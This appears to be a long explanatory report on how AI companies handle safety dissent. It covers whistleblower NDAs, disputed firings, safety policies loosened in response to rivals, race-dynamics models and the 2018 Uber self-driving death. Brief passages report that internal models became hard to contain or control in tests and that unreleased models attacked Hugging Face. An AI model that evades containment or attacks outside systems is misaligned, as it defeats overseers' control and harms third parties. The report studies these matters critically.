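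The exit agreements also led to a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. In July 2024, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) set out the allegations of one or more anonymous whistleblowers whom the law firm represented. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC and required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also objected that staff had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, even where the terms broke securities law.

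The whistleblowers' fourth allegation was that OpenAI made employees give up the awards Congress had created for whistleblowers. The SEC pays successful whistleblowers a portion of the penalties it collects, and such an award is one of the few sums large enough to make up for lost equity. The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure agreement, tell past and present staff about their rights, and fine the company for each improper agreement.

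OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to stop staff from going to regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. But Senator Chuck Grassley said that OpenAI's practices appeared to have a "chilling effect" on whistleblowers, as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. In an August letter to Altman, Grassley (2024) asked how many times since 2023 employees had asked OpenAI for permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether it had permitted each disclosure. An answer of zero would be hard to interpret even if true, because employees who think they need permission may never ask for it.

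The complaint has produced no public ruling. The Information reports that OpenAI has since removed the rule that tied vested equity to non-disparagement. Elsewhere in the industry, contracts still restrict what people can say. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, published a critical book about the company. Its owner, Meta, used an arbitration clause in her contract to bar her from promoting the book. Transformer reports that she stayed silent at a public event in London whenever the conversation turned towards Facebook.

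### Four disputed departures

Dismissals are harder to interpret, because a company that fires someone who has raised a concern nearly always gives another reason. No court has publicly settled any of the four disputes below.

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. In late 2020 managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. She asked who had objected and why, and wrote that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it was accepting her resignation immediately. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant research and that its authors had submitted it too late for proper review.

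Google's account may explain why it rejected the paper, but not why Gebru had to leave at once, since an employee whose managers overrule her can accept the decision and keep working. Google also criticised an email she had sent to colleagues, saying a manager should not behave that way. If the email was the real reason, the dispute is about whether a company may remove someone for how they protest after being overruled. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) describes repeated conflicts at Google between management and staff with ethical or scientific objections.

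Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher at OpenAI, lost his job in the spring of 2024. By his account, he wrote a memo criticising the company's security and shared it with the board after a serious security incident, and OpenAI reprimanded him for doing so. It later fired him for leaking a document. He says the document contained nothing sensitive and that he had shared it with outside researchers for comments, as colleagues often did. He says OpenAI told him explicitly that he would have got only a warning if not for the security memo. OpenAI told The New York Times that his concerns had not led to his departure.

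Saunders's testimony makes it more believable that the security problem was real, but it can't show why OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner's own account says he had also declined to sign the letter in which most OpenAI staff demanded that the board resign after it briefly removed Altman in November 2023. That refusal is another possible motive, since a company might hold it against an employee who had never mentioned security.

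Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in November 2025. He says that he warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that the company fired him in September, days after what his lawyers call his "most direct and documented safety complaints", according to CNBC's report in Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025). He also claims that Figure had dismissed several of his concerns and proposals because it wanted to get a robot to market quickly, as Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports. His claims that managers overruled him and later retaliated are separate, and one could be true without the other.

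Figure denies his claims and says it dismissed him for poor performance, according to The Rundown. A court could check that explanation fairly easily against his performance reviews from before the complaints. No ruling had emerged by early December 2026. Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, makes a similar claim in a lawsuit described in Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). He says xAI fired him shortly before he was due to brief its leaders on safety problems.

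The fourth dispute is about Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, who had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce sexual content. OpenAI fired her in early January 2026. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* reports that the firing followed a leave of absence. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company gave discrimination against a male colleague as the reason for firing her. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

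Others shared Beiermeister's objection. OpenAI's advisory council on well-being had asked the company to reconsider, and in March OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). This suggests that her concern was reasonable, but it is weak evidence about why she was fired, because a company can fire someone for misconduct even when that person is right about a product.

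### Why timing proves little, and why colleagues still notice

A dismissal soon after a complaint can suggest retaliation, but the timing is much weaker evidence for someone who raises concerns as a regular part of the job, such as a head of safety. Someone who raises a concern every month will always have raised one in the month before a dismissal, whatever the reason for it. By contrast, if an engineer has complained once in three years and the company fires her for something unrelated, there is only about a 3% chance that it happens in the thirty days after her complaint.

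Gruendel's lawyers partly answer this by saying that his strongest complaints came last, but it is easy to pick out the most serious complaint afterwards. Better evidence would be an email in which a manager links the complaint to the firing, a record of poor performance that begins only after the complaint, or a colleague who did the same thing and kept their job. It is also suspicious if a company changes its explanation. Most of this evidence is in the company's files, and even an innocent employer may be unable to publish a personnel file to clear its name.

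AIWI reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally, as had 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021. The two figures describe different groups, so they give only a hypothetical ratio. If the groups were the same, people who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went straight to the regulator, but the real ratio could be quite different. Still, a company can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about, and managers learn who is complaining when employees report internally, as AI companies prefer.

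A dismissal can make colleagues more careful even without proof that it was retaliation. With the other numbers in the decision rule's starting case unchanged, a person stays silent once the risk r reaches 9%. Someone who put the risk at 5% before a colleague's dismissal and at 10% afterwards will therefore keep quiet, even if they think the colleague probably deserved it. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the near impossibility of proving retaliation in Beiermeister's case sends a message to everyone still at OpenAI.

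Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, came close to acknowledging such an effect about a week after Gebru left, when he told staff that her departure had led some people to question their place at the company and apologised for that. He did not say that Google had treated her wrongly. The three researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 said that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak, though having just lost their jobs, they were not neutral judges of the mood there.

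An independent reviewer who could see the files and publish a conclusion would help. Otherwise, each colleague has to guess how risky it is to raise concerns, and a cautious person will assume the risk is high.

### Whether AI researchers are too employable to be afraid

One objection to this argument is that good AI researchers have less to fear from dismissal than most workers. AI companies compete fiercely for them, so a researcher who loses a job can find another within weeks.

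Some people who leave AI companies clearly do find work again. Markov left OpenAI and later worked at Anthropic. Coxon made the same move, then resigned from Anthropic too. Gebru founded her own research institute. Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the long-term risks of AI left in the months before August 2024 (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). They would probably not have left in such numbers if they had expected never to work again.

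But the faster a company grows, the more its early staff lose by leaving, however many other offers they have, because a new salary doesn't replace old shares. *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Figure's valuation rose 15-fold between early 2024 and September 2025, when it reached $39 billion. Ignoring dilution from new shares, a grant worth $100,000 at the start would have grown to $1.5 million. A rival can offer the employee a generous new grant, but at today's price and with a new vesting period.

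Being employable also protects workers on visas less. A worker on an H-1B, a common US visa for skilled staff, generally has at most 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. That may be plenty for a famous researcher, but it is much harder for an engineer with children in school, whose next employer has to interview her, make an offer and file the paperwork in time.

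Only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI models, and their senior staff often know one another. A hiring manager who hears that a candidate went to the press can choose someone else without the candidate ever learning why. How often this happens is unknown. Publicly known critics tend to be those who found new work or could afford not to, so the risk may be larger than it looks. Some companies are clearly sensitive about whistleblowing. Transformer reports that when AIWI campaigned for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one of them sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

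Demand for researchers does not protect everyone on a safety team either. Meta laid off hundreds of people working on AI in October 2025, and reports suggested that the cuts fell particularly heavily on safety and privacy staff, including those who reviewed projects for risks. According to Transformer, most OpenAI staff are employed at will, so the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason. When managers are choosing whom to lay off, an employee who held up the last launch may worry about being chosen, even without suspecting them of retaliation.

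The objection is therefore strongest for well-known researchers who have the right to stay in the country and have already sold some shares, and much weaker for a test engineer two years into a first job. Even for well-known researchers, being employable mainly makes it easier to leave, and someone who can soon get a similar job elsewhere has less reason to argue with a manager about a release.

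## Safety commitments under competition at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

An employee who stays to argue about a release has a stronger case if the company has already put in writing what it won't do, because she can point to that promise instead of persuading her managers that the danger justifies a delay. But AI companies write these promises themselves, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have rewritten theirs to allow for what their rivals might do. Competition had a similar, less formal effect at Google in 2023.

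### Google's release of Bard

Google did much of the research that modern chatbots depend on but was slow to release one. Employees later told Bloomberg that the company had worried about the technology's power and the ethics of building it into search (The Star, *Google's rush to win in AI led to ethical lapses, employees say*, 2023). After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google hurried to put similar technology into its most important products within months.

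Google launched Bard, its chatbot to compete with ChatGPT, in March 2023 despite warnings from employees. The company had asked employees to try it shortly before the launch. One called it "a pathological liar", another found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third thought its scuba diving tips would probably kill or seriously injure someone, according to Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). HotHardware's *Google's Bard AI Slammed As A Pathological Liar And Worse Than Useless* quotes another employee who wrote, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch".

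Bad answers in a test are not enough reason to cancel a launch, because the test is meant to find them and every chatbot at the time made things up. More seriously, Bloomberg also reported that Google's AI governance lead, Jen Gennai, had overruled a risk review in which members of her own team concluded that Bard was not ready and could cause harm. Gennai replied that the decision had not been hers alone. She said that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch with disclaimers and stronger safeguards.

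In both accounts, the concern reached people who could stop the launch, and they overruled the reviewers, as managers are entitled to do. Bloomberg also reported, according to The Internet Patrol's summary, that Google had told the staff responsible for the safety and ethics of new products not to get in the way of its generative AI tools or try to kill them. That instruction would be harder to defend. A reviewer who is overruled can come back with better evidence, but one who has been told not to get in the way has little reason to write another review. Google said that it was still investing in the teams that apply its AI principles.

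Google DeepMind now has a published safety framework and an internal safety council. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) mentions both. Such frameworks typically deal with catastrophes, such as biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Dangerous diving advice would probably fall outside them, so an employee with the same worry today would still depend on Google's ordinary product reviews, which are much less visible to outsiders.

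### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision about competitors to its written rules. If another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, it says, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the danger for everyone and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. This is fair, because ChatGPT's refusal to help with a biological weapon does less good if anyone can get that help from another company's chatbot.

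To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, conclude that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to prove it.

If two companies both follow that last condition, they can't drive each other's safeguards down, because neither may go below the other. But a single careless company can still lead the rest to weaken theirs. Suppose three companies have safeguards worth 80 out of 100 and one cuts its own to 40. The other two could fall to 41 without breaking this condition, although they would still have to show that the overall risk had barely changed.

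Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. Other companies have such rules too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review of twelve companies' rules, warns that several of them measure risk relative to competitors, which could let the whole industry's standards weaken together.

Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions without OpenAI having to announce it. As part of the ordinary review, OpenAI has its Safety Advisory Group consider the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leaders can also make decisions without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster", but the board can reverse those decisions.

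All this makes it harder for an objection to succeed. An engineer may know better than anyone that a safeguard doesn't work, but she is unlikely to know how well the equivalent safeguard works at Anthropic or Google, so she loses most of her advantage over the executives once the argument turns to rivals.

The April 2025 clause still appears to be in force, although OpenAI is working on a replacement. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still rated the company's new model against the existing thresholds. In late September, OpenAI said it was working on a framework for the safety documents it wants before any frontier training run continues.

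### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had made a stronger promise, which applied whatever other companies did. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic's system of safety levels required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, according to the original wording quoted by PC Gamer.

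Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risks low. It says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The company describes the reason as a collective action problem, in which each company acting sensibly by itself can produce a result that is bad for all of them. If one careful developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. An executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

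Anthropic retained some promises to delay, but they depend on what its rivals do. In the table, a "highly capable" model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clearly no rival is close | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
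| Every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety case | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it can |
| A rival adopts a much better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match | Make a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily delay |

None of these covers a close race against a careless rival, which is when an employee would most want a promise to cite. In that situation, Anthropic may still go ahead after comparing its risks with its competitors', if its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve.

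Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some now regard AI companies' safety commitments as worthless. He asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. The timing supports the critics, because Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. A board member defended the new policy as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", but the reason to make a binding commitment is that you expect to want to abandon it later.

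A reasonable defence is that a company that knows it won't keep a promise does better to withdraw it openly than to break it quietly, and employees at least learn where they stand. Strict rules can also backfire. Anthropic once required a full round of safety tests every three months, found that this rushed its testers, and extended the interval to six. The old policy was also less firm than its reputation suggested. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave an earlier version only 34%, though this was the highest score of the twelve frameworks assessed.

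Still, the change weakened staff's ability to make the company pause. Under the old policy, the company had to pause if an engineer could show that the required safeguards were not ready. Now the same evidence may only start a discussion about competitors. Anthropic's channel for reporting breaches of the policy doesn't solve this, because going ahead after the proper approvals is not a breach.

Anthropic now writes Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models, and staff with regular clearance can read the final versions without redactions. The company promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. Employees can cite such an admission in an argument, and managers may find it harder to dismiss because they approved it.

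Anthropic released three more updates by the end of May, according to Anthropic (2026). Version 3.1 clarified that the company can pause whenever it thinks it should. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 mostly revised the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. None of them restored the old promise, and the company's freedom to pause is little help to an employee whose managers don't want to pause.

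### Why two companies might both ship a flawed model

An example with invented numbers illustrates the collective action problem. Two companies each have a model with a known flaw, and each can either delay release to fix it or ship it as is. If its rival ships, a company that delays loses 30 because customers leave, as Boeing feared when Airbus brought out a more efficient competitor to the 737. If it ships too, it expects to lose 20 because of the flaw. If its rival delays, a company that also delays loses only 5, while one that ships loses 20 minus whatever it gains by reaching the market first.

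| Company's choice | Cost if the rival delays | Cost if the rival ships |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 5 | 30 |
| Ship, with a market gain of 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Ship, with a market gain of 25 | −5 (a profit) | 20 |

With a gain of 10, each company's best choice depends on p, the probability that its rival delays. Its expected loss is 5p + 30(1 − p) if it delays and 10p + 20(1 − p) if it ships, so it delays only if p is above two-thirds. A company that is 60% sure its rival will delay will therefore ship a model it knows to be flawed, although both companies would be better off if both delayed.

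With a gain of 25, each company ships regardless of what it expects the other to do. Both lose 20, when they would have lost only 5 if both had waited. Shipping leads to a smaller loss whenever the gain is above 15, even for a company that is certain its rival will wait.

Anthropic's promises about rivals make the most sense when it would gain little by breaking them, because they give other companies a reason to expect that if they are careful, Anthropic will be too. When it would gain a lot, the promises work only if rivals believe Anthropic would keep them anyway. That is harder to believe because Anthropic has withdrawn its earlier promise.

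A penalty can solve the problem even if rivals don't trust each other. If a regulator charged 12 for shipping a flawed model and the gain was 25, shipping would cost 7 if the rival delayed and 32 if the rival also shipped. Delaying would be cheaper in both cases.

An employee's warning can have the same effect. If an engineer convinces her managers that the flaw will cost the company 32 instead of 20, they should delay, whatever the rival does. But these figures include only the company's costs. If the flaw would mostly hurt strangers who can't sue, her warning could be accurate and the cost to the company could still be 20.

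### The model in *Racing to the precipice*

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a more extreme race, in which several teams compete to build the first AI, which will transform the world. A team can finish sooner by skimping on safety. The team with the highest score for skill minus safety wins, and its level of safety determines the chance of disaster.

Two teams that know each other's skill are enough to see how this works. Let safety, s, run from 0 to 1 and equal the chance of avoiding disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and the other team's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them. Suppose the leading team is ahead in skill by d and chooses safety s. The other team can overtake it by choosing safety just below s − d, which is worth about s − d to that team. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking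 is therefore worthwhile whenever

s > d / e

The leader can't set its safety level higher than its lead divided by enmity (d/e) without losing the race. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, its safety can be at most 0.4, which leaves at least a 60% chance of disaster. If enmity rises to 1, so that losing is as bad as a disaster, that chance rises to at least 80%.

*Racing to the precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, found that extra teams and extra enmity between them can both increase the danger of an AI disaster, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the danger also increases with how much the teams know about each other. One reason is that a team can't respond to a close race by cutting precautions if it doesn't know the race is close.

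A delay should usually hurt real AI companies less than it does in this model, because they release new AI systems every few months and can fall behind with one without losing everything. The model also treats each team as a single decision-maker, with no engineers who might object.

The result about information is consistent with the example of the two companies, where each needed to know what the other would do, because the two involve different kinds of information. Learning that a rival is careful makes it easier for a company to wait, while learning that the rival is close behind makes waiting harder. This is an argument for publishing evidence about safeguards before evidence about capabilities.

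Homewood and colleagues propose that an independent reviewer check whether a company follows its own safety framework. They argue that this would give competitors evidence that the safeguards are real, and that publishing the results could reduce the pressure to release untested models. They also cite research suggesting that employees may tell outside reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers, although some may censor themselves. Anthropic plans such a review about once a year, to check whether the company followed its procedures but not whether its decisions were right.

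### What staff at Anthropic and OpenAI fear

By late 2026 some employees thought competition between AI companies had gone too far. Mills reported for Axios in November that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Her sources said these models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

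Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. The fear that executives will put profit first is mostly about decisions nobody has made yet, so it is weaker evidence that executives overrule safety concerns than the OpenAI emails are. People are plainly arguing inside both companies, so employees are not completely silent, even if they would not give Axios their names.

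Both companies replied that safety might slow them down. Anthropic gave the example of a recent model whose pre-training, the first large stage of building a model, it had delayed to improve security. It added that keeping a model inside the company does not make the model safe.

Some insiders want to keep the most powerful models inside the companies and sell only products built on them. This would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but it wouldn't take a company out of the race, since its researchers could still use the model to build the next one. Unreleased models can also cause harm, as they did when they attacked Hugging Face.

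In September Anthropic's alignment lead, who works on making models behave as intended, wrote on X under his own name that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". He was quoting an essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about pacing the most advanced work. Publicly agreeing with the chief executive takes less courage than objecting to a planned launch, but the post does show that staff at Anthropic can discuss the speed of development openly.

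### Restraint that costs something

Companies do sometimes hold back when it hurts them. Google was probably hurt the most, because its caution before ChatGPT let OpenAI reach the public first, and Google spent the following months trying to catch up. The rest of the industry may have drawn the wrong lesson from this, that a company that waits will have to rush later.

OpenAI says its September 2026 pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Anthropic must also have lost time by delaying pre-training. Neither company has said how much it lost, so these delays are hard to compare with what they might give up in a closer race.

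A company can also lose less by holding back a release than it seems. Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than those they sell, and they still benefit from them. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years, and few product launches could have brought the company as much prestige.

Slowing down may sometimes be convenient for a company. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman talked to OpenAI's staff in September about coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival companies. OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because its new Astra model was using so much computing power. A company short of chips has less to lose from a pause than it would at another time. Altman may have been sincere,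 but an offer to slow down is more convincing from a company with capacity to spare.

### Calls for shared limits

Leaders of the companies increasingly say that all developers should slow down together. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no AI company can slow down alone without regulators, according to Semafor. In its policy, Anthropic says it would probably be best for outside bodies to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

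OpenAI made its own proposal in November. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits on AI development, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with proof of adequate safeguards required before each increase. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also defended competition, saying it drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power.

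OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and Pachocki has published the company's own scores. Companies need a common measure to set a shared limit. But these scores also reveal how capable a company's models are, and that kind of information increases the danger in *Racing to the precipice*. If companies publish their scores and no limits follow, they will mainly have learned how close they are to one another.

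Calls for a joint slowdown can also give a company a reason not to slow down alone. If an engineer asks for a three-week delay, her managers may say that they agree in principle but are waiting for the rest of the industry. That answer is more sympathetic than the one Google's reviewers got in 2023, but it doesn't change the release date.

Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if a company broke it. Such an agreement might still help when companies gain little from shipping first, because it would give each company more reason to trust the others. It would need a penalty if the gain were large, and OpenAI has not proposed one.

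## Uber's self-driving car programme and the 2018 Tempe death

Most of what outsiders know about pressure inside AI companies comes from the companies, their former staff and reporters. Uber's self-driving car programme is better documented because one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data and video and interviewed staff. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash and lists the safeguards Uber lacked. The main sources on why Uber lacked them are employees who talked to reporters.

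### The race with Waymo

Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive until 2017, thought a rival with driverless taxis could destroy the company, because human drivers could never compete on cost. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) quotes him as saying that if Uber didn't at least tie for first place, "Uber is no longer a thing". In early 2015 the company was far behind Google, whose project became Waymo. Uber hired 40 robotics experts from Carnegie Mellon University and set up the Advanced Technologies Group, which grew to more than 1,000 people.

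The group measured its progress partly in miles. Each test car had an operator behind the wheel who was supposed to take over in an emergency, and employees told Wired that leaders wanted the operators to "crush miles". Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, called the targets "pretty purposely outrageous". By late 2017 the cars were covering 84,000 miles a week, but a car can add miles by repeating the same loop. A former engineer said the operators felt they were going round in circles and that their feedback changed nothing, according to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*.

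Uber's self-driving technology was far behind Waymo's. In March 2018, Uber's cars were struggling to reach 13 miles between operator interventions in Arizona, while Waymo's averaged nearly 5,600 in California, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash*. The roads were different and companies may count interventions differently, but that can hardly explain a more than 400-fold gap. Uber still planned to launch a self-driving service in Arizona by December, according to *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018).

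Staff also faced a nearer deadline, an April visit by the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, for a test ride they called "Dara's ride". He had considered closing the whole project, according to Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash*. Staff who knew this had reason to think their jobs depended on a smooth trip.

### Three decisions about safeguards

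In autumn 2017 Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The second operator had used a laptop to record anything odd the car did, and a new tablet was supposed to let the driver do this alone. Uber told the NTSB that the change allowed it to run more cars. Some employees heard that the aim was to spread labour costs over more miles, though Uber told Wired that cost was not a factor. Running more cars with the same number of operators yields more miles for the same wages, so the explanation Uber gave the NTSB is close to the one employees heard.

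Morris reports that Uber made the change despite some employees' safety concerns. One software engineer told Business Insider that using the tablet was like watching a phone 10 to 15% of the time. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019).

The cars were Volvos, which came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever its own system was driving. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and that the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Both problems were real, but engineers from the two companies solved them within nine months of the crash.

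When Uber's own system detected an emergency that needed harder braking than its normal limits allowed, it waited one second to check the hazard and give the operator time to take over. The car then braked hard only if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even though braking hard would have softened the impact. Uber said the delay was meant to prevent extreme manoeuvres after false alarms.

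The group had turned off emergency braking partly to impress Khosrowshahi on his ride, according to employees and internal documents cited by Matousek and Bort in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*. Slashdot's *At an All-Hands Meeting, Uber CEO Said The Company Deserves Some Fault* summarises a related claim that managers pressed engineers to tune the car for a smoother ride before a big year-end demonstration.

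Comfort and safety are hard to separate in this case. A car that brakes hard for a plastic bag unsettles its passengers and may be hit from behind. Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. An engineer could therefore have had good safety reasons to want less braking. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay in braking might be technically reasonable, but concluded that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable made testing more dangerous. It did not establish that anyone made these choices to give passengers a smoother ride.

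### The last six seconds

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at about 10 p.m., away from any crosswalk. The NTSB reconstructed what the car's system did as it approached her.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 45 | The system reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object |
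| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Her classification switched repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 45 | The system classified her as a bicycle, but not one in the car's path |
| 1.5 | 44 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43 | It recognised an emergency, and the one-second delay began |
| 0.2 | 41 | The delay ended, an alert sounded and the system planned to slow gradually |
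| 0.02 | 39 | The operator took the steering wheel |

Each time the system reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. Uber had also not designed it to account for pedestrians away from crosswalks. Yet Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely.

By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car would have hit Herzberg even without the delay. It was about 22 metres from her when the delay began. If it had started braking then, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, because its software limited how quickly braking could build up. With the looser limit Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been in the low 20s. Predicting her path earlier would have helped much more. In Uber's simulation, its September 2018 software began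 braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided her.

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. A television show was streaming on her phone throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been looking at the tablet, but its data showed no interaction. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to begin reacting in time to prevent the crash.

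### What the investigators blamed

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, which is people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributed all three failures to an "inadequate safety culture". The group had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, though he had no experience in safety management. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's before the crash. Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed.

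Visual Expert, a site on human factors in accidents, argues that blaming Vasquez contradicts the investigators' own analysis. The argument has some merit, because if people are very bad at monitoring automation, as the NTSB concluded, a company that relies on one person to do it should expect that person to fail. But streaming a television show is more than a lapse of attention, and other operators resisted the temptation.

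Operators also had a reason to hide how hard the job had become. On his first day alone in a car in Pittsburgh, Adam Caplinger took a photo at a red light and reported himself. He told Wired that managers fired him after finding that he had kept typing once the car moved off. Phone use was dangerous and Uber had banned it, so the firing was not retaliation for raising a safety concern. But it would have taught colleagues who couldn't concentrate alone to keep quiet about it.

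The NTSB investigation is strong evidence that Uber removed safeguards without replacing them. The evidence that competition and deadlines drove those decisions comes from employees' accounts and leaked documents. None of the 19 findings in the NTSB report concerns Waymo, the chief executive's ride or a launch date.

### Robbie Miller's email

On 13 March, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager for Uber's self-driving trucks, emailed seven executives and lawyers, including Eric Meyhofer, who ran the self-driving group, and Jon Thomason, its vice president of software. In the email, which The Information published that December, Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the operator's behaviour or the technology. He also warned that backup drivers lacked proper training and kept their jobs after repeated mistakes.

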